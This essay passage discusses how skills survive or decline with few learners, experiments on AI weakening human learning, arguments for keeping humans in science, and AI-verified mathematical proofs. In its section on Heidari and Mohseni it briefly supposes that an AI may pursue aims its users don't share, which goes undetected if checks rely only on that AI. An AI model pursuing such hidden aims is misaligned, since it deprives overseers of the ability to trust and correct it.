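Even a tradition with good teachers can decline if too few people learn it. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) modeled this decline using the case of Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia at the end of the last ice age. Henrich argued that over about 8,000 years the Tasmanians lost valuable skills, probably including how to make bone tools, cold-weather clothing, nets, barbed spears and boomerangs.

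In the model, everyone in a generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the generation before. Most copies turn out worse than the original, but learners vary, and a gifted or lucky one may do better. The more people try, the better the best of them is likely to be, and that person becomes the one whom the next generation copies. If the learners' results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with its longer tail on the high side, the expected change per generation is:

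change in mean skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

N is the number of learners. α measures how far a typical copy falls short of the original, so it is higher for harder skills. β measures how much the learners' results vary. The number 0.577 is a mathematical constant that comes from the shape of the curve. Because ln N is the natural logarithm of N, doubling the number of learners always adds about 0.69β.

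The smallest number of learners who can maintain the skill is e^(α/β − 0.577), which comes from setting the change to zero. With α at 7 and β at 1, that is about 616 learners. A harder skill, with α at 8.5 and the same β, needs about 2,760.

| Learners | Change per generation, α = 7 | Change per generation, α = 8.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | −0.72 | −2.22 |
| 616 | 0.00 | −1.50 |
| 2,000 | +1.18 | −0.32 |
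| 5,000 | +2.09 | +0.59 |

The last two rows match Henrich's estimates for Tasmania, where he thought the population had fallen from 5,000 to 2,000, according to *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*. A population that shrank like this would keep improving the easier skill while slowly losing the harder one, even if nobody became less intelligent and nothing else about the island changed.

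In a science, N is the number of people who seriously try to learn a skill, which can be tiny even in a country of millions. The figure of 616 is no reason to worry about small specialties, because nobody has measured α or β for organic chemistry. The useful result is that difficult skills need more learners than easy ones, and can disappear while simpler ones thrive.

### The dispute over Tasmania

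Critics of Henrich have challenged both his evidence and his model. According to a review of the archaeological record, summarised in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Tasmanian technology did not become less complex. The islanders gave up simple bone tools but were then making other, more complex things, including stone tools, clothes and canoes. On this reading, they changed what they made, perhaps for good reasons. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* also notes that some small populations elsewhere have kept highly complex technologies.

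The effect of population also depends on details that are hard to check. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* replaces the Gumbel curve with the ordinary bell curve and finds that shrinking populations still lose skill, but less easily. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) found that population mattered much less when they used the economist Herbert Simon's definition of complexity. They add that the available evidence can't show which definition is right.

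There is also experimental evidence against the model. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports an experiment in which people made paper planes over several "generations". People who could learn from one earlier maker and people who worked alone improved the planes' flight distance by about the same amount. Those who could learn from two or four earlier makers did not improve it, possibly because they had too much to remember. Defenders of the model point to other findings that link larger populations to more innovation. Making a paper plane also takes only minutes to learn, so it is a poor stand-in for a skill that takes ten years.

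The Tasmanian case is too uncertain to support any forecast about science. The model's logic doesn't depend on it, but does assume that people can learn only from the generation just before them.

### Books and machines as teachers

A good library breaks that assumption, and a machine that had mastered the skill would break it more thoroughly. If such a machine taught every generation and never got worse, then with α at 7 and β at 1, the best of 300 learners would be, on average, 0.72 units below it. The loss is the same as in the table, but it no longer accumulates. After ten generations, 300 people who learned only from each other would have fallen by 7.2 units, while the machine's pupils would be as good as its first ones. A single pupil in each generation would be enough to keep the skill going, although that pupil would typically be about 6.4 units below the machine.

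A machine that teaches perfectly removes Henrich's problem but creates another. In his model, everyone tries to learn the skill, presumably because they need it. If the machine also does the work, people may stop trying, and the number of learners, N, can fall to zero even with a perfect teacher available.

The machine also has to keep the skill itself. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) applies Henrich's reasoning to AI models trained on the output of earlier models. Such a series of models is like an isolated population in which each generation copies the last one's skills a little less well. Fresh data are like migrants who bring skills the population lacks.

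The same paper draws on a puzzle that Alan Rogers published in 1988. Copying other people is easier than finding things out, so it spreads. But the world changes, and the more people copy, the more often they copy something out of date. Copying spreads until copiers do no better than people who learn for themselves, and the population is then no better off than if copying had never begun. Some learners therefore have to keep studying the world directly. In science those learners could be machines, so the puzzle is a reason to keep experimenting but not, by itself, a reason for people to do the experiments.

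### Experiments on losing skills to AI

AI may also change how well each person learns. If relying on it raised α from 7 to 8, a field with 1,000 learners would go from gaining about half a unit of skill per generation to losing about half a unit. If AI taught people better, α would fall and the field could maintain its skill with fewer learners. Recent experiments have found that AI can improve or impair learning.

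In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that used Trio, a programming library new to all of them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors. The programmers without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves.

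Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. The four who let it write everything averaged 39%, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, almost as much as the group without AI. These groups are very small and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have been more curious. In an early pilot, 35% of the group without AI used it anyway, which suggests how hard it can be to resist.

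*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports larger experiments, with 1,222 people in all. Participants worked on fractions or reading questions, some with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. In the better controlled of the two fraction experiments, people who had used AI solved 71% of the remaining problems, compared with 77% for the others. In the reading experiment, people who had used AI answered 76% of the questions correctly, compared with 89% for the others, and skipped 8%, compared with 1%. The harm was greatest among those who had mainly asked for answers, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as people who never had AI.

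Two smaller studies suggest the same thing. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of the students who worked alone could accurately recall a line of their own code just afterwards, compared with 48% of those who had used AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles and could ask a simulated assistant for help. Those who were offered cheaper help asked for more of it. How much people improved depended more on how much reasoning they still did themselves than on how often they asked.

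*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) provides the main evidence on the other side. Among 211 people who took supervised tests, those who had previously been able to use an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the others when tested without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained most had used the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they could no longer use it. So AI can teach people, but it can just as easily let them avoid learning, and many use it that way.

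During a colonoscopy, AI can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using this kind of AI. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share of these examinations in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season might explain some of the drop.

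Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Their 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before using AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. The difference between the first and last figures almost disappeared when the analysis adjusted for differences between doctors, because the three with the lowest initial rates did few of the final examinations. The six experienced doctors' results hardly changed, even with AI, so perhaps they had never relied on it.

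Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill fades once the AI is gone. That would help a hospital whose system breaks down for a year, but most hospitals that adopt AI will presumably keep it, as the Polish centres did.

All of these experiments run for minutes or months and measure skills that plenty of other people still have. None follows a field for a generation or tests the judgment that Polanyi thought an apprentice learned from a master, such as knowing which problem deserves ten years of work.

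### A narrower science

AI may also affect which skills anyone practises. The largest study of this, by Hao, Xu, Li and Evans in *Nature* (2026), covered 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI use was associated with a 4.6% reduction in the range of topics scientists collectively covered. Ambitious scientists may have adopted AI sooner, which would explain some of the difference in output but would not so easily explain the narrowing. AI works best where data are plentiful, so it probably draws people towards the same well-studied problems.

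Doshi and Hauser found this pattern in short stories. It matters for the survival of a tradition because a topic that everyone leaves for a generation has no teachers left. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues favour building AI scientists, but in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) they worry that models trained on the same texts will converge on the same methods. If AI also judges grant proposals, it may reward them for resembling earlier ones. They also warn that people will stop acquiring expertise once AI makes it less worthwhile.

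A better AI might correct the narrowing by deliberately varying its methods, but someone would still have to choose among its ideas. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect the cost of a new hypothesis to approach zero, while laboratory time and patients for clinical trials remain scarce.

### Heidari and Mohseni's argument

Most arguments for keeping people in science rely on something that AI does badly, so they weaken with each new model. Heidari and Mohseni avoid this problem in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (October 2026) by assuming that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly without explaining why. They say that people should use its vaccines, but that nobody would know why the vaccines worked or be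 able to carry on the work if the oracle went away.

On one view, an indispensable aim of science is for a human community to understand the world and pass that understanding on. People must be able to explain and challenge results, and keep the skills to work without any particular AI system. No single person has to understand everything, as long as the members of the community do between them.

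One of their three reasons for keeping a scientific tradition alive is that understanding is an achievement with intrinsic value, beyond the knowledge it brings. Many people would agree, but playing the cello has intrinsic value too, and that doesn't determine how many cellists a government should pay.

The instrumental reason is that people who understand a system can notice when it goes wrong. AI that has been accurate so far may fail in a new area or pursue aims that its users don't share, and a check that relies entirely on the AI can't rule this out. This is the strongest of the three because it gives even people with no interest in science a reason to fund it. It might, however, justify only a corps of well-trained inspectors rather than a whole scientific culture, and Heidari and Mohseni accept that it would be weaker if people could verify that AI was safe. But inspectors need somewhere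 to train, and Henrich's model suggests that a small corps would struggle to maintain the hardest skills on its own.

The third reason is self-determination. A society governs itself only if it can decide together what to pursue, and people can't contest what they don't understand. Heidari and Mohseni compare this to an election. Even if an AI could predict the winner with certainty, announcing the prediction would not replace the vote. The comparison works well for choosing research questions but less well for understanding the answers, since most voters already decide on vaccine policy without knowing much immunology. However, those voters can question human experts on both sides.

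From these reasons Heidari and Mohseni derive a test with two conditions for handing a research task to AI:

1. The scientific community can still independently understand, defend and contest the results, and will keep the skills to do so.
2. Accountable humans still judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

The test gives different results in different fields. AI can search and screen papers for a review, because the understanding comes mainly from putting the findings together. It can't replace an ethnographer who lives among the people she studies, because her relationship with them is the method. AI may do most of the checking of results, provided the researchers already understood them. Students should do the central tasks themselves until they are competent. Since nobody can see whether a student used AI at home, Heidari and Mohseni would have universities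 check with oral examinations and live analyses. Shen and Tamkin's pilot suggests that promises not to use AI are unreliable.

Scientists can use the test to decide what to hand over, but it doesn't cover the situation in Chiang's story, where human scientists handed nothing over and metahumans got ahead of them. Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that following their advice would not be sufficient, and that AI companies are not bound by the scientific community's norms in the way scientists are.

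### What it might cost, and who counts

Slower research can lead to more deaths. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, so if human-led research delayed a cure by six months, about 300,000 more people would die.

Heidari and Mohseni reply that their test governs what scientists may claim to understand, not what doctors may use. Doctors gave general anaesthetics for more than a century without fully understanding them, and they still prescribe lithium that way. An AI could find the malaria cure, clinical trials could show that it worked, and patients could have it while researchers tried to explain it. This avoids most of the deaths, but only if people study the machine's discoveries afterwards instead of delaying them. Heidari and Mohseni concede that the money and talent spent on explaining old results could have gone into finding new ones.

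They also allow research to skip human understanding altogether in an emergency, if the stakes are exceptional, the people affected or their representatives decide democratically, the researchers disclose it, and the results get priority for later study. But malaria's toll isn't exceptional, since it is the same every year. If ordinary deaths on that scale qualify, much of medical research could claim the exemption, and if they don't, someone has to justify to the families why a treatment was delayed for the sake of understanding.

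Another objection is that everyone in science already depends on things they don't understand. Few doctors could design an MRI scanner, and this doesn't harm medicine. On this view, an AI with a good record deserves the same trust as an engineer. Heidari and Mohseni answer that when a doctor trusts an engineer, there is still a person who understands the work and whom others can question and hold responsible. If no human understands an AI's result, the community as a whole has lost that understanding.

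This argument is convincing about an oracle that never explains itself, but less so about an AI that explains itself as well as Gowers imagines. A doctor could question such an AI more thoroughly than they could question most engineers. An AI still can't be held responsible as an engineer can, since it can't lose its job or its good name. A profession that trusts an AI instead of its engineers may also stop training new ones.

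A scientific community can accept a theorem from any source, even if no human understands it. Some would count AI as a member of the community, so that the community understands whatever the AI understands. Merton's first norm, that scientists should judge claims without regard to who makes them, seems to favour this view, but it only concerns which claims to accept.

Heidari and Mohseni don't rule out admitting AI systems to the scientific community. They point out that communities decide who belongs and have changed their rules before. If AI systems could one day answer for their claims as scientists do, it would be hard to refuse them. Heidari and Mohseni insist only that AI's understanding would not give humans understanding, and that science exists to serve human ends. A defender of machine successors, such as Moravec, would reject the second claim, and Heidari and Mohseni set aside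 whether AI might have ends of its own that science should serve. Their argument is therefore for people who already want humans to remain in charge of their own affairs.

### Tradition when nothing needs doing

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines the more extreme case of a world that has solved its practical problems, where machines do everything better than people and it is safe to let them. People would lose their jobs, and much of what they do in their spare time would lose its point. There would be little reason to exercise if a pill kept everyone fit, or to study if a machine could put knowledge straight into a person's head.

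Bostrom looks for purposes that people could still have alongside a more capable intelligence, and tradition is one of them. Some traditions require people to do something themselves. A family that honours its grandmother by cooking her recipes every year would not honour her by having a robot cook them, however good the food, because the purpose includes who does the cooking. People could set themselves artificial goals, as they do in games, but a tradition has the advantage of providing a goal they don't have to invent. It comes from people they care about, and others are counting on them to continue it.

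Science could become a tradition of this kind. A group might carry on doing physics by hand because Newton and Marie Curie did, and because their own teachers did. It would be a living practice if they trained newcomers and argued about what counted as good work. But it would fit awkwardly with what those predecessors wanted. Curie isolated radium to find out something that nobody knew, not to honour anyone. Jimenez and colleagues insist that the central aim of science is to understand nature, and that science is not entertainment or performance.

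Understanding is the part of that aim that could survive, because a child would still have to learn why the sky is blue even if machines could already explain it. Each generation starts out ignorant, so it would always have something to find out, even if it was never the first to do so. It is uncertain whether enough people would spend ten years on that. Bostrom's scenario also assumes that it is safe to leave everything to the machines. Heidari and Mohseni's instrumental reason suggests that science would be among the last kinds of work to lose its practical purpose, because someone would first have to establish that the machines could be trusted.

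## Whether humans can understand science done by a superior intelligence

People can judge whether to trust a machine's science only if they understand at least part of it. Chiang's editor thinks humans could understand part of what metahumans do, and that working it out would be real science. In November 2026, computers confirmed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, until then the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. No human fully understands the proof, so mathematicians can use it to test the editor's view.

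### Texts, devices and a distant collider

The human scientists in Chiang's story began by interpreting texts, because terabytes of metahuman publications existed in translation. The editor presumes that the translations are "not entirely inaccurate". The scientists then began studying the crystal structure of metahuman appliances to learn the physical principles behind them, not to make rival products. Most recently, they have begun to observe metahuman research sites from a distance, which the editor admits is by far the most speculative approach.

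Reading the texts, dismantling the devices and watching the collider under the Gobi Desert differ in how easily an interpreter can discover a mistake. Someone who thinks a text explains why bodies reject tissue can run an experiment, and someone who has taken an appliance apart can predict what it will do with one component missing. People who watch the collider can't change anything about it. Distance alone doesn't rule out knowledge, since nineteenth-century astronomers worked out which elements the Sun contains by comparing its light with the light of hot gases in a laboratory. But nobody in the story has a smaller metahuman collider to compare with the one in the desert. Reading the texts and dismantling the devices therefore count as science, while watching the collider might become science.

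As the editor hopes, humans may well notice uses for metahuman inventions that metahumans overlook, but they don't need to interpret the inventions to do so. Bayer began selling aspirin as a painkiller in 1899. Around 1950 Lawrence Craven, a family doctor in California, noticed that patients who took a lot of it bled more easily, and he began giving it to men to prevent heart attacks. Nobody explained how aspirin worked until 1971, so Craven relied on what he knew about his patients. Humans might likewise go on finding uses for metahuman inventions even if every attempt to interpret them failed.

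### Whether some truths are closed to human minds

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks humans can never understand some truths. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that theory. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and humans can grasp things that monkeys can't, so he sees no reason to assume nothing lies beyond humans. His main candidate is the link between the brain and consciousness. We know consciousness through introspection, which doesn't show us the brain, and the brain through our senses, which don't show us consciousness. He argues that neither could ever give us the concept that connects them.

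By contrast, the physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that humans can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. He considers humans universal in a similar way to ordinary computers, any of which can carry out any computation that another can, given enough time and memory. A superior mind might think faster and remember more, but people can build machines that give them extra speed and memory.

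A person can carry out a computation without understanding it. A clerk could check a machine's proof by hand, line by line, and know that each step followed from earlier ones, but still have no idea what the proof was about. Deutsch's argument therefore also depends on the claim that people can always find an explanation they can grasp. There is some historical support for this claim. Nobody can picture four-dimensional space, but students learn to prove theorems about it within weeks.

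McGinn's view has a different weakness. Nobody can tell a problem that human minds are closed to from one that people haven't solved yet. The Riemann hypothesis went unsolved for 167 years, but that was no evidence that human minds were closed to it.

People reach limits of time and memory long before any limit of principle, and logic shows how severe those limits can be. Suppose a computable formula could take the length of any provable statement and give a maximum length for its shortest proof. A computer could then decide whether any statement was provable by trying every proof up to that maximum. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for ordinary arithmetic, so no such formula exists. Some short theorems must therefore have only enormously long proofs. McGinn would have no reason to call such a proof closed, since every step could be easy, but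 nobody could finish reading it before the Sun burned out.

Better ideas can sometimes make a proof much shorter. Kurt Gödel pointed out in 1936 that some theorems with very long proofs in one logical system have short ones in a stronger system. When a machine produces a vast proof, people can't tell from its length whether the theorem needs a proof that long or whether a better idea would reduce it to fifty pages.

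### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The best experiment on learning from a superior mind comes from chess. Lisa Schut and colleagues published it in PNAS in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. Its neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues looked for patterns in these numbers that reliably separated the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from those it considered but rejected, and treated each pattern as a possible concept.

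They then discarded most of these candidates. They tested whether a concept was new by checking whether AlphaZero's own games captured it better than human games did. They tested whether it was teachable by training a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, and kept the concept only if that version then did better in positions it hadn't seen.

Finally, they recruited four of the world's leading grandmasters, who first chose moves in a set of these positions, then studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and then faced new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set, though some improved much more than others.

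This supports the editor's case for studying devices, since the researchers found knowledge inside a machine that could not state it, and people learned some of it. But the study had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to an unusual kind of puzzle. The players were also never given the concepts in words. They had to work them out from the moves they were shown, much as Polanyi's apprentices learned by watching a master.

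Most importantly, Schut and colleagues filtered for teachability, keeping only concepts that a weaker program had managed to learn. That was sensible for their purpose, and the result shows that people can learn some of what a stronger mind knows, but it leaves open how much of the rest they could learn. The researchers could also read every number in AlphaZero's network, whereas Chiang's scientists have to deduce how an appliance works from its crystals.

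### The four-colour theorem

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which led to mathematicians' first big argument about a proof that nobody could check by hand. The theorem says that four colours are enough for any map if neighbouring countries must have different colours. Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need a fifth colour and considered the smallest of them. They showed that this map would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. A computer then worked for more than 1,000 hours to show that, if a map containing one of these arrangements needs a fifth colour, some smaller map does too. There can therefore be no smallest map that needs a fifth colour, which means that no map needs one.

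As Heidari and Mohseni recount, mathematicians debated whether Appel and Haken had proved the four color theorem or merely shown it to be true. They came to accept the proof partly because people had designed its strategy and understood both the strategy and the program. A person can follow the argument without looking at any of the 2,000 arrangements, and can see why checking them settles the question.

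The precedent is less encouraging about whether people later come to understand such a proof. Later mathematicians cut the list to 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier produced a formal proof, in which a computer can check every step. But after half a century nobody has found a proof short enough to check without a computer, so mathematicians are sure the theorem is true but still can't give a short explanation of why.

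### The machine proofs of 2026

Formal proofs used to take enormous human effort. Lean, the best-known language for writing them, began at Microsoft in the early 2010s as a way to check software, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields Medal winner, had a result that no other expert knew enough to vouch for. He turned to people who write formal proofs, and they confirmed it in half a year, according to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*. Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn told Spektrum that a one-page textbook proof took days or weeks to formalise, even with all its concepts already in the computer.

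AI has removed most of that labour. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reported in September that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had formalised the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and that this had attracted little attention. The blog describes a new use for Lean as a kind of time stamp, which lets people claim a theorem before writing it up in a form anyone can follow.

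In October, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a set of 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI said the others could contain errors. The newsletter Understanding AI counts 706 significant results, while *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that counts 377, most of them from a single prompt.

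Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November after months of work with Claude. Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers, in 1859. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below a number x. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by less than (√x · ln x)/(8π) for every x above about 2,700. When x is 10^24, the error is at most 2.2 trillion in a total of about 18 billion trillion primes, or roughly one part in eight billion.

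Alpöge built on a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Stepanov limited how many solutions an equation can have by constructing a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at each solution, there can be at most 100 solutions. Mathematicians find repeated zeros by differentiating, but a whole number such as 7 has no useful derivative.

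Alpöge instead used a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. In the extracts from his note in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he credits Claude with suggesting √X lifts for a sum over numbers up to X, which would be a thousand lifts for numbers up to a million. He writes that he guided the work to the right setting and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line".

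### What the checkers confirmed

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean without a version for human readers. Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any such proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities of Lean and its standard mathematics library, Mathlib, answered them within a day of the release.

1. Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? It is Mathlib's own statement, which experts had already examined.
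2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
3. Does the code prove that statement and not an easier one? Two independent tools confirmed that it does.
4. Could the proof be exploiting a bug in Lean? Several checkers accepted it, including some that other people had written in different programming languages.

Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of the checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. Although Sutherland ran his checks with the help of Claude Code, another Anthropic product, the checkers themselves are conventional programs, and many other people got the same result.

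It would be unreasonable to doubt the hypothesis after this. People can also be sure what the machine has proved without reading the proof, because the formal statement is only a few lines long. Chiang's interpreters, by contrast, don't even know whether their translations are accurate.

### What nobody understands yet

Alpöge's own understanding has gaps. According to Mint, he says he presented a complete argument before mastering a "massive neighbourhood" of the surrounding mathematics. International Business Times UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) lists higher-rank automorphic forms, a complicated kind of highly symmetrical function, among his weaker areas. He took part of his account of the argument from a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense".

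Alpöge probably did more to shape this proof than anyone did for most of OpenAI's results, since he chose the analogy with Stepanov's argument. But Appel and Haken understood their whole strategy and used the computer only to check cases, whereas Alpöge understands how his strategy begins, and Claude supplied much of the rest.

A second draft proof appeared a few hours after his announcement. Its author, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had worked on it for nearly twelve years without AI. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that he and his former supervisor, Brian Conrad, had planned another year of work. Conrad said silence would have strengthened the belief that human creativity needs AI. The 940-page draft has a wider aim than Alpöge's proof, but it is unfinished. On page 522, Masullo left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about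 where certain zeros lie, which is what the hypothesis concerns.

Within about eight hours, readers had used AI models to find possible problems in Masullo's draft. He wrote it for people and presumably understands his own argument, but nobody yet knows whether it works. Alpöge's proof does work, though no one can yet explain why. AI models can also examine the human manuscript far faster than people can examine the machine-written one.

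In early December, the Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist James Maynard was excited to see a solution but noted that still no human fully understood it, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to pay, and its president said that the rules came from "a pre-AI era". unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft explaining the methods to other mathematicians.

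### How long it would take to read

*Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the length of the written proof as 60,000 pages. At 20 pages a day, which is fast for research mathematics, one reader would need 3,000 days, or a little over eight years. One of the independent checkers checked the formal version in less than 28 minutes. Alpöge first claimed that the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but admitted three days later that the figure was a joke.

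A hundred mathematicians could divide the 60,000 pages among themselves and finish in a month, but each would have read only 600 of them.

Mathematicians already face a similar problem with the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. About a hundred people proved it in articles that run to well over 10,000 pages. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the work was complete, but one part had a serious gap that took until 2004 to close. Still, each part had an author whom others could question, and a few experts knew how the parts fitted together, whereas parts of Alpöge's proof have no human author. But Lean would have caught a gap like the one in the classification at once.

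Alpöge bets that most of the proof is unnecessary. If nine-tenths of it could be cut, one person could read the remaining 6,000 pages in ten months. But the reader would first need to know the background, and the number theorist Filippo Nuccio says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

### Verified and understood findings

Heidari and Mohseni have a vocabulary for this situation. A verified finding is a result whose correctness people have checked by accepted methods, whether or not any person can explain it. An understood finding is a verified one that members of the human scientific community can also explain, defend and contest. If machines produce results faster than people can absorb them, the share of verified findings that anyone understands will fall. Heidari and Mohseni propose four rules for managing the gap:

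1. A paper that reports a result found by AI states whether any human can explain why it holds.
2. An argument that relies on a result nobody understands says so.
3. Funders and institutions treat explaining a verified result as research, and pay and credit people for it.
4. This work starts with results whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, results that many others depend on, and results that affect decisions about what science should pursue.

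Number theorists have long followed something close to the rule about relying on other results. In hundreds of papers, they explicitly assume the Riemann hypothesis or its generalised version. Gary Miller showed in 1976 that the generalised hypothesis would justify a quick test for whether a number is prime. Eric Bach later showed that the test only has to try values up to 2(ln n)², which is about 106,000 for a number n of 100 digits. Alpöge's proof covers the version of the hypothesis that the test requires, so a programmer can now rely on the test without assuming the hypothesis or knowing what a theta lift is.

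The old warning meant that a result might be false, whereas the new one would mean that nobody could explain it. Programmers have little reason to care whether a result can be explained, and might soon drop the new warning. It would be more useful to the people who decide what to explain next, because they could see which unexplained theorems the most work depends on.

Understanding takes time, however good the rules are. Suppose 100 teams each needed three months to understand one of OpenAI's manuscripts. They would need about two years to get through the October release alone. If a release of that size came every month, they could study less than 5% of the manuscripts. Nobody knows how long a typical manuscript would take, but if these figures are even roughly right, the teams' choice of what to explain first matters a great deal.

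Understanding why the Riemann hypothesis is true might be a fairly low priority. Many other theorems depend on it, but it is very unlikely to be wrong, and no patient or power grid depends on anyone knowing why it is true. Understanding why a drug works is more important, because the drug might stop working or harm people in ways its trials were too small to detect.

### What mathematicians want from a proof

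William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal for his work in topology, says in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians' job is to advance human understanding of mathematics. He would have thought a verified proof left most of that job undone. He thought the argument over the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubts about its truth, and that people wanted to understand the proof as well as know the result.

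Thurston had also seen what can happen when one mind gets far ahead of everyone else. As a young man he proved theorem after theorem about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and wrote them up in a style that few people could follow. Within a few years mathematicians were leaving the field, and some advised others not to enter it because he was "cleaning it out". He was sure that plenty of interesting work remained. When he later made great advances in three-dimensional geometry, he put much of his effort into showing others how he thought so that they could prove theorems of their own, and that field flourished.

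Thurston nearly emptied a field even though he was human, wrote in English and went to conferences. This makes it quite realistic that some of Chiang's scientists give up when metahumans take over. People responded differently once Thurston changed what he gave them, which suggests a remedy. A company might do less harm by releasing ways of thinking, problems for students and partial results than by releasing hundreds of finished proofs at once.

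Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, wants mathematicians to give less credit for proving a theorem first and more for digesting proofs. He made this case in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, his 2026 lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, as McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes*. Digesting a proof includes explaining, reviewing and publishing it, as well as what Tao calls canonicalisation, in which a theorem gets its "right proof rather than its first proof".

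This would make interpretation a respected part of mathematics, which is what Chiang's editor wants for science. Mathematicians already do some of it, since textbooks rarely contain a theorem's first proof. But changing who gets credit is hard when universities, prize committees and newspapers reward whoever was first. The proposal also assumes that a machine's proof contains something worth digesting. Tao said in March that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields. Alpöge's proof may contain either, but it is still too long and rough for anyone to tell.

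### Tsimerman and Deng

Mathematicians disagree about how long they will have any part in finding proofs. Jacob Tsimerman and Yu Deng, who had both just won the Fields Medal, gave very different predictions at a press conference in July 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Tsimerman, who announced there that he was joining OpenAI's safety team, expects AI to become "robustly superhuman" very soon at what professional mathematicians now do. Deng thinks mathematicians will supply new theories and ideas while AI handles technical details, and that mathematicians will redefine what counts as a technical detail as AI improves.

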